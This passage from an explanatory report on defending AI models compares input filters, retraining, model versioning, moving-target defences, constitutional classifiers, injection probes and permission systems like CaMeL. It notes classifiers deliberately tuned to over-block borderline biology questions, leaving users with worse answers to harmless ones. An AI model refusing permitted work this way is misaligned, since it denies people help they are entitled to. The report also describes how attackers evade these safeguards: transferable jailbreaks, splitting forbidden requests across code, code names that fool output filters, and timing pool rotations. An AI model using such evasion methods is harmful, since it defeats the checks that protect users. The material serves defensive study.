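The owner must also keep the training data and the hidden faces secret. In Neo's design, the owner moves them to an offline server after recovery, leaving only what the service needs. A thief who obtained all the training data could train dozens of versions with other faces and look for attacks that work on all of them. Such attacks might not fit any stolen version closely enough for the filter to detect them. The tests used only 10% of the data, so they don't show whether the filter would catch these attacks.

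The stolen versions have to stay online because the filter uses them. An attacker who had no part in the first seven thefts would therefore get all eight versions in a single break-in.

A thief can also get round the filter by querying the new version and using its outputs to develop an attack, because there is no reason to expect such an attack to fit a stolen version especially well. Shan and colleagues assume that the thief can make only a limited number of queries, and leave this kind of attack to other defences. But some black-box attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries, as described earlier, so a high query limit may give little protection.

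Finally, Neo assumes that the thief can't easily get a similar model elsewhere. That may hold for a hospital's private classifier, but many companies build language models by fine-tuning a public one. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight public chat models. They built jailbreaks using the public model and other models derived from it, without querying the target. Their strongest method succeeded on both the public model and the target in 63% to 89% of cases, depending on the public model. An older gradient method succeeded in 9% to 40%.

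A company whose fine-tuned model is stolen could fine-tune the same public model again with different data. The results from Tan and colleagues suggest that the replacement would inherit many of the old weaknesses, and that an attacker might find them without stealing anything. However, the tested models hadn't been trained to resist transfer, so the experiment doesn't show that every fine-tuned replacement would fail.

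### Changing models before any theft

Moving-target defences change the model regularly, whether or not anyone has stolen it. This avoids having to detect a theft. Morphence, which appeared in 2021, keeps a pool of models in service and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries:

1. Start with one accurate model and add small random changes to its parameters to make ten others.
2. Retrain each one on differently rotated or shifted images to restore its accuracy and make it more distinct.
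3. Use adversarial training on some of the ten.
4. Answer each query with the prediction of whichever model is most confident.
5. After 1,000 queries, switch to a new pool prepared in advance.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) compares the original system with a revised one. On CIFAR-10, the original system's accuracy under the CW attack was 41%, against 1% for a single model with adversarial training. Under PGD, its accuracy was about 10%, no better than an undefended model's and below the 14% with adversarial training. The attack examples were generated on the original base model, so the tests measured whether they transferred to the pool. The attacks also allowed much larger changes than the 8 levels per pixel used in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests.

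The failure against PGD came from the fourth step. Nearly all the attacked images went to models without adversarial training, because those models gave wrong answers with high confidence. Morphence-2.0 adds a detector that sends unusual images to the adversarially trained models. This raised accuracy under PGD to 28% or 52%, depending on the threshold, but the threshold that gave 52% lowered accuracy on clean images from about 83% to 79%. Amich and colleagues didn't design attacks to evade the new detector, so these gains may not hold against attacks that do.

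They also tested whether a new pool of models stops old attacks. On handwritten digits, 87% of attacks that had fooled the first pool failed against later ones. On CIFAR-10, only 21% failed. Frequent replacement has much the same weakness as replacement after a theft, because each new pool comes from the same base model and learns the same task.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested Morphence and three other moving-target defences on Android and Windows malware. The attacker had no copy of any deployed model. In one attack, the attacker used the defence's outputs to train four substitute models of different types, then submitted only programs that fooled at least three of them. This attack's highest evasion rate against any of the defences was 96% on each of two Android datasets and 42% on the Windows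 dataset.

Attackers who altered each program step by step, using the defence's answers as a guide, did even better on average. They typically needed fewer than 150 queries, far below the 1,000 after which Morphence changes its pool. Rashid and Such edited lists of program features under rules meant to preserve what the malware does. They did not build and run the altered programs, so real attacks might be harder.

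Two of the defences hardly changed models in practice. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and MTDeep kept choosing the same model. Morphence did change its models, but attackers could work out when. Rashid and Such submitted the same program thousands of times, watched for a change in the answer, and estimated that the pool of models changed about every 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the next change.

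StratDef, which mixes different types of model and chooses among them as queries arrive, resisted transferred attacks best. On one Android dataset, fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded, although attacks guided by queries worked much more often. Rashid and Such recommend using varied types of model, changing them on a schedule that users can't control, and assuming that attackers will learn the settings. They also recommend monitoring for suspicious series of queries, because changing models does not reveal an attack.

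### Does either idea work for language models?

A search of research papers through 2026 found one test of rotation on language models, from 2023, and none of Neo-style recovery. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) reports that choosing at random among several language models reduced attack success from 37.5% to 0%. Another survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), notes the computation such defences require.

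The zero attack success rate needs testing against newer attackers before a blue team relies on it, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences that had reported near-zero rates. Choosing a model at random also gives an attacker who keeps trying more chances to succeed. If a jailbreak works on only one of eight models, ten attempts have a 74% chance of reaching that model at least once.

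Neo would be harder to adapt to large language models. It trains every version from scratch, which is affordable for an image classifier but would be very expensive for a large language model. Fine-tuning would be cheaper, but the versions may still share many weaknesses. The filter would also have to compare the probabilities of whole answers. Two versions can word the same harmless reply differently, so normal differences in probability might be large enough to hide an attack.

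Neo also benefits from a pattern in image attacks that may not hold for text. Loosely optimised images were harder for the filter to detect, but they seldom transferred. Jailbreaks and prompt injections in ordinary language can transfer well without being closely fitted to any one model. For example, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in a public competition often worked on the other models too. A first test of Neo on language models should therefore include attacks written by people as well as strings optimised on the stolen version.

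## Choosing and combining the defences

Most blue teams will need to combine defences, because each of the three fails to stop some attacks. Neo, for example, pairs a new model version with a filter.

| Attack | Input sanitisation | Retraining on attacks | Versioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Reduces | Reduces | Aids recovery if an update caused the weakness |
| Jailbreak | Reduces | Reduces | Aids recovery if an update caused the weakness |
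| Prompt injection | Reduces | Reduces | Aids recovery if an update caused the weakness |
| Data poisoning | Reduces, if the team cleans its training data | Reduces at best, and may hide a backdoor | Aids recovery |
| Model theft | Does nothing | Does nothing | Aids recovery, with a filter that uses the stolen version |
| Tampering with model files | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents altered files from loading |

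The only outright prevention works only if the model's signature is checked every time it loads and nobody has stolen the signing key. Preventing model theft depends mainly on access controls and query limits.

The defences also differ in speed and cost.

| Defence | Time to deploy | Running cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | Hours for a rule, days to weeks for a new detector | Computation on every input, plus false alarms | Attackers reword the attack |
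| Retraining | Usually the next release | Nothing per query, but a training run and new tests each time | The model learns to resist the training attacks and little else |
| Versioning | Minutes if the old version is still running, about a day in ChatGPT's case | Storage and spare capacity | Old weaknesses return |

### The same model with and without filters

Most researchers test one defence on their own choice of attacks, so their success rates can't show which defence works better. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by running the same jailbreaks against a version of Anthropic's Claude that relied on its safety training and against the same model behind two filters.

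Both filters are language models trained to classify text. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic generated the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new data.

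In an automated test about chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against the model alone and fewer than 5% succeeded against the model with filters. The attacks included disguises absent from the filters' training data. A second test used a sample of prompts people had written to try to beat an earlier prototype.

| System | Attack success rate on the sample |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | about 16% |
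| Claude with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with the prompt filter | 2% |
| The same, with both filters | 0.5% |

Safety training contributed very little here. Even the untrained model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had reworded many questions into harmless ones. The experiment also doesn't show how Claude would have done if Anthropic had retrained it on these attacks.

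The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. But those filters covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

A much stricter prototype produced the most impressive result. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too many refusals for a commercial product. Participants also found an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

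Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, describes a public test in February 2025. In a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 exchanges with a filtered model. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout, which a blue team in daily operation would not do. The participants also had an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out.

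### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the attacks that had beaten the older filters. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a computer program. Others had the model use code names, so that its answer looked innocent to a filter that couldn't see the question. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

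The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the question and answer together. To save computation, they put a probe in front of it, which is a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the full filter, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Computation, relative to older filters | High-risk flaws found per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
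|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and credible. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last figure comes from a single flaw in about 198,000 attempts. At the older filters' rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also weaker because the systems protected different Claude models. Outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, which used the small filter followed by the large one.

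The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the older filters, as rebuilt for the paper, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from resetting thresholds.

### Comparisons on agents

For agents, the best evidence of this kind is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Gray Swan, the company behind the public competitions, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports the results with and without probes that check the agent's tool outputs for injected instructions.

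| Model | Attack success without probes | Attack success with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Choosing a different model could help as much as adding a filter, since Sonnet 5 without probes did about as well as Opus 5 with them. The probes cut the success rate per attempt, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke nearly every scenario.

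The test favoured the attacker, who had trained on the same scenarios. On a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, Fable 5.1 failed only 0.1% of the time on a first attempt.

Anthropic also tested browser agents on 110 scenarios, with attacks prepared against an older model. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic combined the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. That is a good result against fixed attacks, but nobody had adapted them to the combined safeguards.

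### When layers fail together

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model behind it also fails on 10%. If the failures are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attacks. If they coincide completely, both miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general, when the layers miss shares a and b of attacks, the share that gets past both is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where r is the correlation between their failures. With a and b both at 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × r. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent layers.

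Published results can give a rough idea of how independent two layers of defence are. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic found that its improved filters reduced the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, so about 14% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did. On Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without filters. If the same share had still succeeded with the filters, the rate would have been 1.1%. The measured rate was 1.4%, which suggests that the filters and the model's own resistance are close to independent.

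The coding results look quite different. Based on attack success rates with and without probes, about 20% of the attacks that worked on Opus 5 got past the probes, compared with 81% for Sonnet 5. The most likely reason is that the few attacks good enough to work on Sonnet 5 were also hard for the probes to detect, though the probes may also work less well on that model. A team that multiplied the probes' miss rate on Opus 5 by Sonnet 5's failure rate would have expected about 4% of attacks to succeed, but 16% did.

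One layer of defence can weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that checks for requests to help with cyberattacks and passes those it flags to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful injection was among these requests, and none was among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In effect, a safeguard against misuse was rolling back individual requests to a version with weaker protection against injection. However, the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, and the fallback made no difference on the fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

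Layers are less likely to miss the same attacks if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, which reads Claude's internal state, and the filter, which reads the text, agreed less closely about jailbreaks than two filters did. They also found that combining the probe and filter caught more attacks than combining two filters.

Even weak defences can limit the damage when combined. The secret-keeping experiment described earlier, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested several defences against the same adaptive attacker, which made ten attempts per round. Input sanitisation, which used word patterns and a screening model, was the first to fail badly, in round 39. The longest-lasting defence that relied on the model failed in round 277. When all these defences were combined without the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks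 leaked something, but none obtained a secret. None of the defences involved retraining, so the experiment can't show what retraining would have added.

A team can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often set off safety monitors. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of success per attempt, stopping the attacker after five attempts instead of a hundred would cut the overall chance of success from 63% to about 5%. This works only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

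### Would tighter permissions do more?

Removing the assistant's email tool would close its main leak without any of these three defences, which is a serious objection to spending so much effort on them. Narisetty and colleagues likewise treat prompt injection in agents primarily as a question of what the agent may do, and only secondarily as a problem of detecting malicious text.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is one of the most thorough designs of this kind. It works roughly as follows:

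1. One language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information that the plan needs.
3. The system labels each piece of information with its source and with who may see it.
4. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks the labels against a set of rules before every tool call.

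If an employee asks the company assistant for a supplier's delivery date, the plan will contain a search and an answer. A planted document can't add a step that sends an email, but it can still give a false date, which the employee may believe.

This protection makes the agent less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. Designs that only check each tool call are simpler. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own permission system with Progent under matched conditions, and neither let any attack succeed. Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for the new system. In a separate test, the new system reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points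 in interactive use.

Other designs label information without fixing the whole plan in advance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that one of these, FIDES, needed 22% to 30% more turns than a basic labelling system when both used OpenAI's o4-mini. A version with extra planning, meant to let the agent work more independently, needed two to three times as many turns as the basic system.

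Setting a plan in advance is much harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan must allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

Somebody must also decide what an agent may do. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses a small, security-focused operating-system kernel to restrict an agent to the functions it needs. For each AgentDojo task, the researchers took those functions from the benchmark's own solution. A company has no such solution for requests its employees haven't made yet, so it will probably permit too many functions or too few.

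A permitted tool can still do harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a restricted system is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can still get data out in a plausible message. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that checks on single calls can't express rules about a whole sequence of calls, such as a ban on emailing outsiders after reading private records. Labels can also be wrong, for instance if an attacker tricks a user into pasting a malicious document as their own words.

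Narisetty and colleagues complain that researchers have tested permission limits almost entirely on fixed attacks. Such tests once made filters look more effective than they were. Fixed code is probably harder to manipulate than a language model, but the small adaptive test of Progent described earlier is not enough to establish this.

Still, the objection is largely right for agents with dangerous tools, and a team should remove unnecessary permissions before it trains a filter. The objection doesn't apply to a malware detector or to a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, where the harm lies in the answer itself. Some assistants also need to read private records and write to outsiders, so a filter and a well-trained model have to stop the attacks that those permissions still allow.

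### A procedure for choosing

A blue team with a new finding can work through five questions.

1. What is at risk? If the attack leads to an action, such as a payment or an email, start by restricting the action. If the harm is in the answer, filter the answer as well as the prompt. If a model file is at risk, check signatures and control access to it.
2. What access does the attacker have? Someone who can only plant a document calls for checks on documents, and someone who can query the model thousands of times calls for query limits too. If the attacker has the parameters, assume they can prepare attacks in private, and test the defence accordingly.
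3. Can the team change the parameters? A company that rents its model usually has to rely on filters, permissions and the provider's next version. A company with its own model can retrain it and, as Chen and colleagues point out, still put other safeguards around it.
4. How soon is a fix needed? If attackers are already using the method, begin with a permission change or a rule. Roll back if the weakness arrived with a recent update. Retraining can follow.
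5. How much error can users bear? A strict filter may suit a supplier portal, where 100 false alarms a month would take staff a little over three hours at two minutes each. The same error rate on every chat message would drive users away.

Developers can change how strictly a classifier blocks requests after a model is released. Anthropic deliberately set Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block more borderline requests than those on earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then announced an update that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Users didn't have to wait for a new model, but until August many of them had been getting worse answers to harmless questions.

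In the company assistant, a planted document led to leaked data in 18 of 100 attempts. The asset is private data, and the attacker can only upload files. On the first day, the team deletes the document from the index, limits outgoing email to approved recipients and writes a rule for the upload filter. It tests the rule on stored harmless files before switching it on. Swanda and colleagues speed up this testing at Cisco by storing the scores of unchanged detectors and computing only the effect of the new rule.

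In the earlier arithmetic, the filter alone brought the leak rate down to 9% and the recipient check alone to 2.4%. Together they give

0.60 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.012,

or 1.2%. Multiplying is more reasonable here than for two filters, because the recipient check compares an address with a list, and rewording the document doesn't change the address.

For the next release, the team trains the model on the red team's attacks and on new variants, keeping some of both for testing. If it uses a provider's model, it can send the attacks to the provider and test the next version it receives. It should test the new model with the filter on and off. If the model seems safe only with the filter on, the training may not have helped, and the model would be exposed whenever the filter fails.

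Before the release, the red team compares the old and new models under adaptive attack, with the other safeguards off. If successful attacks rise from 18 to 35 in 100, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the team should keep the old model. If it discovers the problem only after release, it rolls back the model but keeps the new filter rule and the recipient check, because neither caused the problem. It should also make sure that no fallback still sends requests to the withdrawn version.
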